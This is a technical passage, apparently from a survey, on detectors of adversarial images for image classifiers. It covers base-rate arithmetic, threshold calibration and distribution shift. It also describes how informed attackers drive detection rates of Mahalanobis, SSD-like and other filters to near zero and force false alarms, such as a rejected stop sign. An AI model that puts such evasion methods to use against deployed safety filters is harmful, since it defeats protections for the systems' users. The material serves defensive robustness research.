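With the two weaker classifiers, the detector caught more of the harmful attacks than expected under the assumption. With the strongest classifier, many of the images it flagged were already labelled correctly, so it improved accuracy less than expected. Adding a detector can never reduce robust accuracy by this measure, because every rejected attack counts as a success for the defence. Routing can reduce accuracy, as it did for C&W on MNIST.

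Under this convention, a filter that rejects every input would have perfect robust accuracy but be useless. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends reporting how rejection affects clean accuracy, preferably as a curve over all thresholds. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports the detection rate, accuracy on all inputs, and accuracy on accepted inputs alone. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports accuracy with no rejection and with a rejection threshold of 10%, which makes systems easier to compare.

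Accuracy on accepted inputs can also mislead on its own. At the 95th percentile, the rejecting version of the CIFAR-10 system would correctly label 83.6% of the benign images it answered, slightly more than the 83.3% for routing. But it would answer only 92% of benign images, so only 76.9% of all benign images would get a correct label. A fair comparison needs the shares of correct, wrong and missing labels, separately for benign and attacked images.

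*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) proposes a more gradual rule, which counts rejecting an image as an error only if the image was altered slightly or not at all. The cutoff for a slight alteration can be set anywhere from zero to the full perturbation limit. At zero, the only rejections counted as errors are those of unaltered images. At the full limit, the measure becomes ordinary robust accuracy. Plotting the results for every cutoff shows whether a system's apparent robustness depends on rejecting images it should have been able to classify.

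Whether to reject flagged images or route them to the robust branch depends on how harmful a missing label is compared with a wrong one. The robust branch mislabels 48% of flagged PGD images, so rejecting them is better if a missing label does less than 48% as much harm as a wrong one. It may mislabel only about 25% of flagged benign images, in which case rejecting them is better only if a missing label does less than about a quarter as much harm. The operator can't tell which flagged images are attacks and has to choose one response for all of them, so the better choice also depends on how common attacks are.

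## Where should the threshold go when attacks are rare and ordinary inputs vary?

If one query in 1,000 is an attack, a million queries contain 1,000 adversarial images and 999,000 benign ones. With its threshold at the 95th percentile, the CIFAR-10 filter caught 44% of PGD images and flagged 8% of benign ones. At those rates, it would flag 440 attacks and 79,920 benign images, so about one flagged input in 180 would be an attack.

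If π is the attack rate (the base rate), the share of flagged inputs that are attacks is

P(attack | flagged) = π(1 − β) / [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α]

When π is small, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks depends mostly on the false-positive rate α. Catching every attack at the same α would only raise that share from one in 180 to one in 81. With detection still at 44%, α would have to fall from 8% to 0.044% for half the flagged inputs to be attacks.

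The formula is Bayes' theorem, and ignoring π is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) applied the theorem to intrusion detection, the automated search of computer logs for break-ins. The fuller version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), assumes a site with a million log records a day and two intrusions that leave traces in ten records each. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false-alarm rate must be one in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. The detection rate matters much less, since catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them lowers the share of real alarms only from two-thirds to 58%. The anomaly detectors in Axelsson's survey, which flag whatever is unusual, all had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high.

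Axelsson worried mainly that the security officer investigating the alarms would soon learn to ignore them. A routing system has no such officer and labels every image, so a ratio of 180 to one doesn't in itself make the filter useless. The filter is worth using if the attacks it catches make up for the extra mistakes on benign images.

### When a lower threshold raises overall accuracy

Overall accuracy is (1 − π) × clean accuracy + π × robust accuracy. If lowering the threshold costs ΔC points of clean accuracy and gains ΔR points of robust accuracy, overall accuracy rises when π·ΔR is greater than (1 − π)·ΔC, which means

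π > ΔC / (ΔC + ΔR)

Amich and colleagues found that moving the threshold from the 95th percentile to the 90th on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy by 3.90 points. The table gives the attack rate above which the benefit of the move would outweigh that loss.

| Attack | Change in robust accuracy (points) | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | +23.85 | 14% |
| SPSA | +5.07 | 43% |
| FGSM | 0 | never |
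| C&W | −0.41 | never |
| Equal mix of the four | +7.13 | 35% |

These attack rates are very high. Axelsson says that a site where 30% of activity was intrusive would already have a serious problem. Unless PGD attacks are common, the higher threshold gives better overall accuracy.

The same formula gives the attack rate above which the filtered system is more accurate than the undefended base model. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the system was 0.29 points less accurate on benign images and 18.06 points more accurate on PGD images, so it breaks even when PGD attacks make up about 1.6% of queries. If one query in 1,000 were an attack, then over a million queries the system would make about 2,900 more mistakes on benign images and 180 fewer on attacked ones. The break-even rate is very rough because the 0.29-point difference amounts to only about 15 of the 5,000 test images.

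The second case is Yun and colleagues' layer-inconsistency detector. Their system rejects flagged images, and rejected attacks again count as successes. The table uses their results for FGSM on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The last column, calculated from the break-even formula, gives the attack rates at which each setting has the highest overall accuracy.

| Benign images flagged | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best when the attack rate is |
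|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 92.49% | 25.75% | below 1.6% |
| 1% | 91.77% | 71.43% | 1.6% to 14% |
| 5% | 88.53% | 91.54% | 14% to 41% |
| 10% | 84.60% | 97.26% | 41% to 76% |

Yun and colleagues also propose a rule for operators who don't know the attack rate. They prove that overall accuracy is never lower than the product of clean and robust accuracy, and they choose the threshold with the highest product. Here, that threshold flags 10% of benign images. But the product is a loose bound, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two accuracies and so can't be lower than the smaller one. The smaller one is 88.53% at the 5% threshold and 84.60% at the 10% threshold, so an operator who wants the best guaranteed accuracy should choose 5%. If the operator knows that at most 1% of queries are attacks, both methods give the 1% threshold.

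### The 5% convention

Tests of attack detectors, like tests of OOD detectors, commonly set the false-positive rate at 5%. Xu and colleagues chose 5% rather than the threshold with the highest accuracy on their test set, half of which was adversarial. They explained that real inputs are mostly benign, so a detector with a high false-positive rate would be useless for many security tasks.

The rarity of attacks is a good reason to choose a low false-positive rate, but not 5% in particular. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, a filter that catches every attack and flags 5% of benign images will still flag about 50 benign images for each attack. Using the same false-positive rate makes detectors easier to compare, but operators should choose the rate for a deployed filter based on how often they expect attacks and how much harm each kind of error does.

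### Counting some errors more heavily

Overall accuracy treats a successful attack as no worse than an ordinary mistake. An attacker picks the image and the moment, so the operator may want to count each mistake on an attacked image as w ordinary ones. Lowering the threshold is then worthwhile if

w > (1 − π)·ΔC / (π·ΔR)

At an attack rate of 1%, a successful PGD attack on CIFAR-10 would have to do about 16 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake to justify the lower threshold (99 × 3.90/23.85). At one attack in 1,000, the factor is about 163. For SPSA, the two factors are 76 and 768. For FGSM and C&W, no amount of harm would justify the lower threshold, because it doesn't improve accuracy on those images.

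A factor of 16 would be hard to defend for a service that sorts holiday photographs, but it could be far too low for one that checks identity documents. The attack rate is harder to judge than the harm, partly because attackers can change it. The rate also depends on what the operator counts. Yun and colleagues allow Square, a black-box attack, 5,000 queries. If every attacked image took all 5,000, 28 images would account for 14% of a million queries, although nearly all of those queries would be probes rather than finished attacks. For this calculation, the operator should count the images on which a wrong label does harm.

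### How precisely a percentile sets the false-positive rate

Like Sehwag and colleagues, Yun and colleagues set the threshold with held-out benign images, and they keep a further separate set to put the detector's scores on a common scale. For a target rate α and n calibration images, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and the filter flags any image that scores higher. With 1,000 images and a target of 5%, k is 951. If a new benign image comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. Only the top 50 places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 50/1,001, just under 5%.

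This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With any one set, the true false-positive rate will be higher or lower, with a standard error of about √(α(1 − α)/n). For a 5% target, this gives the earlier figures of 2.2 percentage points with 100 images and 0.7 with 1,000, and 0.2 with 10,000. Yun and colleagues checked this by drawing 100 calibration sets of each size and measuring the false-positive rate on 5,000 other images.

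| Calibration images | Average FPR | Standard deviation (points) | 95% of sets at or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.25% | 2.00 | 8.32% |
| 500 | 5.50% | 0.89 | 7.12% |
| 1,000 | 5.31% | 0.59 | 6.20% |
| 2,500 | 5.51% | 0.25 | 5.76% |

The standard deviations are a little lower than the formula predicts, especially in the last row. This is probably because all the sets came from the same pool of 5,000 images, so the larger ones overlapped heavily.

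An operator who wants to be fairly sure of keeping the false-positive rate below 5% has to aim for a lower rate on the calibration images. With 1,000 of these images, a threshold near the 96th percentile of their scores, which flags about 4% of them, would keep the true false-positive rate below 5% about 95% of the time.

Very low false-positive rates need far more data. For half the flagged inputs to be attacks, the rate would have to be 0.044%, which requires at least 2,270 calibration images. With fewer, the rule sets no finite threshold and the filter flags nothing. With exactly that many, the threshold would be the single highest score. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the target rate would take about 227,000 images. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 in total, too few to measure a filter accurately at the false-positive rates that rare attacks require.

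### When benign images change

The percentile rule works only while new benign images resemble the calibration images. Yun and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to benign CIFAR-10 images without changing the threshold. They kept only the images whose predicted label stayed the same. This probably lowers the false-positive rates, because their score gives extra weight to images near the decision boundary.

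| Noise limit | FPR with the 1% threshold | FPR with the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.93% | 4.77% |
| 8/255 | 1.05% | 4.46% |
| 32/255 | 12.38% | 17.51% |

Noise of 8/255 had almost no effect, although the same detector catches about 85% of FGSM images with changes of that size, so its score evidently depends on more than the size of the change. With noise of 32/255, the false-positive rate rose to 3.5 times its target at the 5% threshold and 12 times at the 1% threshold. The strict thresholds that suit rare attacks may therefore be the most sensitive, in relative terms, to changes in benign images.

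Yun and colleagues also applied five stronger or more familiar changes. They first kept the original 5% threshold, then reset it using benign images changed the same way.

| Change to benign images | FPR with original threshold | FPR after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

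If a tenth of the benign images became pixelated in this way, the overall false-positive rate would rise from 5% to about 12%. Recalibrating the threshold fixes this without retraining the detector, but the operator has to notice the change and collect a new benign sample that reflects it. If attackers can get their own images into the sample, they can raise the threshold. Axelsson lists a similar weakness in anomaly detection, that an attacker may gradually teach the detector to accept illegitimate activity as normal.

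Recalibration can also reduce detection, because a threshold high enough to pass unusual benign images will pass more attacks. The five-change experiment reports only false-positive rates, but a related analysis by Yun and colleagues gives an idea of how much detection is lost. It covers 12 combinations of dataset and classifier and sets each threshold using either one of three kinds of benign change or all three together.

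| Calibration images | FPR on crops | FPR on mirrored images | FPR on noisy images | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops only | 5.00% | 26.61% | 22.31% | 96.12% |
| Mirrored only | 23.68% | 5.00% | 23.27% | 97.76% |
| Noisy only | 65.60% | 54.25% | 5.01% | 79.83% |
| All three | 5.61% | 4.26% | 4.80% | 88.41% |

Calibrating on all three changes brought every false-positive rate close to 5%, but the detection rate was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than when calibrating on crops or mirrored images alone. The exact numbers won't apply to a deployed filter, because one of the two scores in this analysis compares each altered image with its original, which a deployed filter doesn't have.

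Tests that vary only the attacks won't show whether false alarms rise when ordinary inputs change. In a large evaluation of intrusion detectors, detection fell sharply on new kinds of attack, but false alarms didn't rise. The background traffic had stayed the same, so Axelsson suspected that the evaluation did little to test whether the detectors would accept new but harmless activity. The CIFAR-10 experiment in *Morphence-2.0* has the same limitation, because its benign test images came from the same collection as the tuning images. Even when ordinary inputs don't change over time, the overall false-alarm rate can hide large differences between kinds of image, so some defences set a separate threshold for each class.

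### Is a novel benign input a false alarm?

An OOD detector is designed to flag unusual photographs, which a detector built on layer inconsistencies might ignore. In tests by Sehwag and colleagues, SSD flagged about half of the CIFAR-100 images at the threshold that passes 95% of CIFAR-10 images. Suppose 1% of the queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier are photographs like those in CIFAR-100 and 0.1% are PGD attacks, of which the filter catches 44%. The filter would then flag about 11 of these photographs for every attack it catches.

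Researchers disagree about which of these flags are errors, even within OOD detection. Under the standard in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a newer version of the shared benchmark, a blurry photograph of a dog still counts as ordinary because a classifier should recognise the dog. This goal is new-class detection. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) contrasts it with failure detection, which treats an altered image as ordinary only if the classifier labels it correctly. The table applies both definitions, and an attack filter's definition, to four flagged images.

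| Flagged image | New-class detection | Failure detection | Attack detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry dog, classified correctly | error | error | error |
| Blurry dog, misclassified | error | correct | error |
| Benign animal outside the known classes | correct | correct | error |
| Adversarial dog, misclassified | error | correct | correct |

A filter meant to detect failures should flag a blurry photo of a dog that the classifier mislabels, but one meant to detect only attacks should let it through. Existing detectors don't closely match either goal. Every OOD detector tested in *ImageNet-OOD* responded to changes in appearance, and *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that the leading methods of the time relied so heavily on appearance that they easily mistook altered images of familiar classes for images of unfamiliar ones.

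Whether flagging a novel but non-adversarial image counts as an error depends on what the operator's system does with flagged images. In a routing system, an animal outside the known classes doesn't reduce accuracy, because neither branch can label it correctly. In a system that rejects flagged images, rejecting that animal is useful because any label would be wrong, but rejecting a dog that the classifier would have recognised loses a correct answer. A driving system that hands control to a person on unfamiliar ground has even more reason to flag novel, non-adversarial inputs.

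False alarms do the most harm when the operator uses flags to accuse someone. Xu and colleagues suggest that detection could help an online service identify malicious clients and exclude their inputs. If each benign image has an independent 8% chance of being flagged, an honest user who sends 20 images has an 81% chance of at least one flag. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly when few users are hackers, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times instead.

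Waiting for several flags from the same user would help if false alarms were independent. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an attacker who sends only PGD images. Each flag would then multiply the odds that a user is an attacker by 44/8 = 5.5, so four flags on four images would raise the probability from 0.1% to about 48%. But someone with an unusual camera or an interest in rare animals may send many novel images, and would then collect flags as steadily as an attacker. Waiting for more flags would only make the mistaken accusation look stronger.

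A better distance measure might separate attacks from novel benign images, but a defender can't choose that measure from benign training data alone. Li and colleagues argue that only a few feature dimensions help distinguish a given kind of outlier, and that models typically can't identify those dimensions without examples of such outliers. A defender who wants to flag attacks and pass unusual photographs would therefore probably need examples of attacks, which the basic form of SSD doesn't use.

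## What happens to the error rates when the attacker knows about the filter?

Amich and colleagues measured their filter's detection rates on FGSM and PGD images made to fool only a classifier. An attacker who knows about the filter can also try to keep the score low, and few detectors still work against such an attack. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested a simple Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 with an attack aimed at the detector's score. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector caught none of the attacked images.

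### What the attacker knows

The table lists three levels of knowledge and the attacks that Amich and colleagues ran at each level.

| Attacker's knowledge | What the attacker can use | Attacks in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | The classifier's internals | FGSM, PGD, C&W |
| Query access | The whole system's answers to chosen images | SPSA |
| Full knowledge | The internals of every model, the encoder and the threshold | None |

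The FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks targeted the base model, so the false-negative rates for PGD on CIFAR-10 (56% at the 95th percentile and 0% at the 90th) apply to an attacker who has a model closely related to the deployed classifier and ignores the filter. A better-informed attacker could still use the same images, so the worst-case rates are at least this high and may be much higher.

Even an attacker who ignores the filter can get past a distance score with small changes. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) ran PGD against a CIFAR-10 classifier with changes limited to 1/255, a single brightness level. The classifier's accuracy fell from 94.08% to 25.38%. A Mahalanobis detector that flagged 5% of benign images flagged only 7.13% of the attacked ones, barely better than flagging images at random. Amich and Eshete reported that SSD's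 score stayed above the threshold for FGSM changes about a quarter of this size. The encoders and attacks differ, but the contrast is another reason to treat Amich and Eshete's result with caution.

SPSA uses the outputs of the whole system, so the filter's decisions affect the attack even if the attacker doesn't know about the filter. The CIFAR-10 system was still far more accurate under SPSA than under PGD (70.06% against 28.19% at the 95th percentile). This is probably because SPSA is a weaker attack, since it also did less damage to the undefended model. A stronger attack with the same access could therefore reduce the system's accuracy further.

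Amich and colleagues also tested whether replacing the models stops an attacker from reusing images. They ran SPSA against the first pool of models and tried the successful images on the next four pools. About 87% of these images no longer worked on MNIST, but only about 21% stopped working on CIFAR-10, so an attacker could still reuse most of the CIFAR-10 images.

They argue that even someone who knew their whole method would struggle to reproduce a given pool, because random noise goes into every model. This argument doesn't cover the detector. An attacker who obtained the encoder and the threshold could predict which images pass.

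### An attack can succeed through either branch

Against a fully informed attacker, the system gets credit for an image only if it gives the right label after every allowed change. Let f_U and f_R be the labels from the undefended and robust branches. The system fails on an image x with true label y if, for some change δ within the limit ε, either of these holds:

- s(x + δ) < τ and f_U(x + δ) ≠ y. The altered image passes the filter and fools the undefended branch.
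- s(x + δ) ≥ τ and f_R(x + δ) ≠ y. The filter flags the altered image, which then fools the robust branch.

The earlier weighted averages for system accuracy use a fixed false-negative rate. But an attacker who knows about the filter can target whichever branch is easier to fool for each image, and needs only one change that works.

The table shows what could happen to 100 hypothetical images if changes that pass the filter do not fool the robust branch.

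| Some passing change fools the undefended branch | Some flagged change fools the robust branch | Images | Two-branch system | Robust branch alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 15 | Right | Right |
| Yes | No | 35 | Wrong | Right |
| No | Yes | 10 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Yes | Yes | 40 | Wrong | Wrong |

The robust branch alone would withstand every attack on 50 images, but the system would do so on only 15. It would fail on the other 35 because the filter would send their altered versions to the undefended branch.

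The system can in principle resist attack on an image where the robust branch alone would fail. This happens only if every change that fools the robust branch passes the filter and the undefended branch is right on every altered version that passes. Such images are probably rare, because PGD fools the undefended CIFAR-10 model about 90% of the time.

With a lower threshold, fewer altered images can reach the undefended branch. If the threshold is low enough, the filter sends every image to the robust branch, and the system's clean accuracy falls to that of the robust branch. An operator who expects informed attackers therefore has to give up some or all of the clean accuracy that the filter was meant to preserve.

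### Robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that if a filter could stop even attackers who know about it, it could also be used to build a robust classifier, though a very slow one.

The proof concerns systems that reject flagged images. Such a system is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects it. Requiring the right label for x itself rules out a system that rejects everything. Tramèr uses the system to build a classifier that never rejects. Given an image x̂, which someone may have altered, the classifier works as follows:

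1. Run the original system on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the original system is robust on x to attacks of size up to ε, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. The search in step 2 will always find an image the system accepts, because x itself is accepted and is within ε/2 of x̂. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, so it is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The original system is robust at that distance, so it labels any image it accepts there correctly. The new classifier is therefore correct under attacks of size up to ε/2 on every image where the original system was robust to attacks of size up to ε.

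The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves a converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. However, the detector's clean accuracy may be as low as the classifier's robust accuracy.

Step 2 requires finding an accepted image among all those nearby, which is intractable for a neural network, so the theorem doesn't provide a classifier that anyone could deploy. Tramèr uses it to check whether published claims are plausible, and it doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 implies a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best CIFAR-10 classifier of the time without extra training data reached about 79%. Researchers know of no way to make classifiers much more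 robust by spending more computation on each image, and the evidence suggests that the main shortage is data. A claim like this therefore deserves as much scepticism as a claim of a sudden leap in robust classification. The argument would be weaker if someone found a way to turn extra computation into robustness.

To compare published detectors, Tramèr uses a simple bound:

robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − (FPR + FNR + error rate on benign images)

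He applied this to 14 detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best available. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later attacks broke several. The table gives three examples, including a Mahalanobis detector that Kimin Lee and colleagues published in 2018.

| Detector | Data and limit | Claimed robust accuracy with rejection | Best robust classifier at half the limit |
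|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |

The same check works for the SSD filter. Suppose the CIFAR-10 system rejected flagged images, and its error rates for FGSM at the 95th percentile held for every attack. With 8% false positives, no false negatives and a 16.4% error rate on benign images, its robust accuracy with rejection would be at least 75.6% at a perturbation limit of 0.3. This would imply a classifier with at least 75.6% robust accuracy at half that limit, 0.15 or about 38/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached only 44% at 13/255, a limit about a third as large. The filter's detection rate for FGSM is therefore very unlikely to hold against an informed attacker.

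The MNIST figures don't fail the check as clearly. If the filter makes no errors of either kind and the benign error is 0.28%, that would imply about 99.7% robust accuracy at a limit of 0.15, and Tramèr lists a classifier with 94% at the larger limit of 0.25. The filter's error rates on MNIST could still rise sharply under an adaptive attack, but the theorem gives less reason to expect it.

A routing system never rejects an input, so it is already a classifier, and its accuracy can be judged at the full perturbation limit rather than half of it. The CIFAR-10 system's 52.04% accuracy under PGD at a limit of 0.3 would be remarkable if it were the accuracy under the strongest possible attack, but it much more likely reflects an attack aimed at a different model.

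### A detector trained against informed attackers

Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. It then learns to give the right label on attacked images designed to fool both networks, while staying close to the classifier's output on benign ones. The score is

A(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for the class that the classifier chose)

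If the classifier labels an image "dog" and the verifier gives that label a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.1. If the verifier gives that label a probability of only 0.05, the score is 0.95.

The filter's threshold for each class is the 95th percentile of the scores of held-out benign images that the classifier assigns to that class. If there are fewer than 20 such images, the filter uses the 95th percentile for all held-out images. Separate thresholds allow for differences in the verifier's usual confidence across classes. If it tended to give lower probabilities to cats than to ships, for example, a single threshold would flag too many cats and too few ships. On new CIFAR-10 images, the false-positive rate averaged 5.55%.

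The table shows the share of successful attacks that the verifier detected at a 5% false-positive rate. All the attackers knew about the verifier. APGD is a variant of PGD, and the attack in the next column starts from AutoAttack images and refines them with PGD. These three attacks had a limit of 8/255, while C&W had an L2 limit of 3.0.

| Data | PGD | APGD | AutoAttack, refined | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
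| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 38.6% | 39.0% | 2.7% |
| SVHN | 41.7% | 42.1% | 43.0% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | 46.9% | 47.0% | 46.9% | 62.0% |

The verifier was trained only on PGD attacks but did equally well against the other two L∞ attacks. Since both closely resemble PGD, this is fairly weak evidence that it works against unfamiliar attacks. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it flagged a smaller share of C&W images than of benign ones, although its AUROC for C&W on CIFAR-10 was 64.5%.

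The size of the C&W changes may explain part of this. Changing every value in a 32 by 32 colour image by the full 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, so a limit of 3.0 allows a considerably larger change overall. STL-10 images are 96 by 96 pixels. If the experiment kept that size, the same change gives a distance of about 5.2, which makes 3.0 a comparatively tight limit. This explanation fits the pattern in the table, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't test it.

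They also tested four simpler detectors, each against an attack aimed at its own score. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. The energy score uses all the classifier's outputs, and the activation detector uses its internal features.

| Detector | AUROC | Attacks detected at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 79.10% | 38.83% |
| Mahalanobis, diagonal | 0.55% | 0% |
| Activation detector | 3.03% | 0% |
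| Energy | 1.92% | 0.60% |
| Confidence | 2.72% | 0.50% |

The Mahalanobis detector did a little better on the other datasets, but caught only 1.43% of attacks on SVHN and 0.17% on STL-10. Its distance is diagonal, which means it ignores correlations between features. SSD uses the full covariance matrix and a separate encoder, so its error rate could be different.

There is still good reason to expect SSD to do badly, because its encoder isn't trained on adaptive attacks, and the verifier's advantage came almost entirely from that training. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, removing it cut the verifier's AUROC under PGD from 81.66% to 0.98% and raised the share of attacks that passed from 53.80% to 99.80%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also used "signatures" to make the training attacks resemble genuine images of the target class. These helped the verifier's clean accuracy but not its detection, and its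 average AUROC under PGD was higher without them, at 83.24%.

This makes the verifier similar to an adversarially trained classifier, and the training similarly lowers its accuracy on benign images. On the same benign CIFAR-10 images, the classifier was right 93.43% of the time and the verifier 85.70%. The lower accuracy mostly doesn't affect users because the classifier still supplies the labels.

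With its class-specific thresholds, the verifier let 57.23% of successful PGD attacks through. When its false positives and the classifier's ordinary errors are also counted, Tramèr's bound gives a robust accuracy with rejection of roughly 30% at 8/255. This figure is low enough to be believable, since classifiers have far higher robust accuracy at 4/255.

It would also make a poor routing system. The classifier mislabels all of the 57% of successful attacks that pass, so even if a robust branch were right on every flagged image, the system would correctly label only about 43% of successful attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same limit, with no filter. The attacks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough that the robust model alone looks safer against informed attackers.

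### Making ordinary images trigger the filter

An attacker can also try to cause a false alarm. Chen and colleagues describe small changes to a familiar image that make an OOD detector reject it. In their example, a car's detector rejects an altered stop sign, so the car doesn't take the correct action.

Flagging an image that someone has tampered with can still deprive the user of a correct answer, even though the flag isn't a false positive in the usual sense. The published false-positive rates don't include these losses because they cover only unaltered images.

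Chen and colleagues altered familiar and unfamiliar images together. With a limit of 1/255, this cut the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 from 88.53% to 32.54%, but the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from false alarms. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks on familiar and unfamiliar images separately. The table gives the average AUROC over eight sets of unfamiliar images, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a limit of 8/255. ATD is the paper's own detector, trained on attacked images of both kinds.

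| Detector | No attack | Ordinary images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, large pretrained model | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

These AUROCs set a lower bound on the false alarm rate under attack. Suppose the threshold flags 5% of unaltered ordinary images. Each of those images outscores every unfamiliar image below the threshold. Before the attack, ordinary images outscore unfamiliar ones in only 0.5% of pairs, so at most 0.5/5 = 10% of unfamiliar images can be below the threshold. After the attack, ordinary images have the higher score in 86.4% of pairs, so at least about 76% of them (86.4 − 10) must be above the threshold, up from 5%.

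Tests that attack only the classifier miss much of this weakness. Azizmalayeri and colleagues retested OSAD, a defence whose developers had attacked the classifier but not the detector. OSAD's AUROC was 81.3% when the attack targeted the classifier and 54.4% when it targeted the detector.

A flag forced by an attacker, like an ordinary false alarm, usually does less harm in a system that routes flagged images to a robust branch than in one that rejects them. The harm from routing is greater if the same change also makes the robust branch misclassify the image.

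A user has little to gain from making the filter flag their own image. The risk is greater when attackers can alter the input to someone else's system, as with the stop sign, or want to cause so many alarms that the operator stops trusting them.

### Hardened detectors solve a different problem

Some OOD detectors now resist both kinds of change much better. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2025) describes one called AROS. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features from an adversarially trained classifier. AROS then takes points from the unlikely regions of these distributions as artificial outliers, so it needs no outlier images.

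AROS then passes the features through a layer that changes them gradually, following a differential equation. Training encourages ordinary features and artificial outliers to settle at separate stable points. If an attack shifts the features slightly, they should drift back to the same point, and the detector's decision should not change.

The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. The attacks altered both sets by at most 8/255.

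| Detector | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 92.2% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| ATD | 82.0% | 37.1% | 36.2% |
| AROS | 88.2% | 80.1% | 78.9% |

Of the detectors compared here, CSI is the most similar to SSD, because it also learns by contrasting images without labels. Its collapse is further evidence that contrastive training alone doesn't protect a detector from direct attack. AROS loses much less accuracy, although it isn't especially accurate even before the attack. When 95% of ordinary images pass, it misses 39.3% of unfamiliar images without an attack and 45.2% under PGD.

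Both the adversarially trained features and the stability training contribute to AROS's robustness. Its AUROC under PGD fell from 80.1% to 56.7% with features from an ordinary classifier, and to 17.6% with a standard classification loss in place of the stability training.

A robust OOD detector is meant to let an adversarial image of a cat pass, so these results don't make AROS a good attack filter. Results from an earlier hardened detector suggest that such detectors do let these images pass. Chen and colleagues trained a detector called ALOE on altered in-distribution and OOD images, and it flagged only 8.85% of the PGD images made against a CIFAR-10 classifier at 1/255, compared with 7.13% for the ordinary Mahalanobis detector.

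For SSD, resisting forced false alarms conflicts with catching attacks, because the score depends only on the image's features and can't reflect whether the classifier still gives the right label. The verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far also uses the classifier's answer. When the classifier labels an altered image of a cat, a good verifier should agree with "cat" and let the image pass, but disagree with "dog" and flag it.

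## Do other detectors built on self-supervised features make fewer errors?

Some detectors built on self-supervised features make fewer errors, as long as the attacker doesn't know about them. BEYOND, which compares an image with altered copies of itself, caught 82.8% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255, while flagging 5% of benign images. A Mahalanobis detector caught 52% in the most similar test of a distance score, by Lorenz and colleagues. But when the attack also targeted BEYOND, the whole system withstood as few as 8% of the attacks.

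### BEYOND compares an image with its own copies

He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, first described BEYOND in a preprint. The figures here come from the version that He, Yang and colleagues (2024) published under the same title at ICML, a machine learning conference. Like the verifier in the previous section, BEYOND looks at the classifier's answer as well as the image. It works as follows:

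1. Make 50 altered copies of the image by mirroring, cropping, changing the colours and removing colour. The alterations are the same for every image, so the result doesn't depend on chance.
2. Let the classifier label the original image.
3. Pass the original and the copies through a separate self-supervised encoder. One small network on top of the encoder labels each copy, and another produces a representation of each image for comparison.
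4. Count the copies whose label matches the classifier's label for the original.
5. Count the copies whose representation has a cosine similarity to the original's above a set cutoff.
6. Flag the image if either count is too low.

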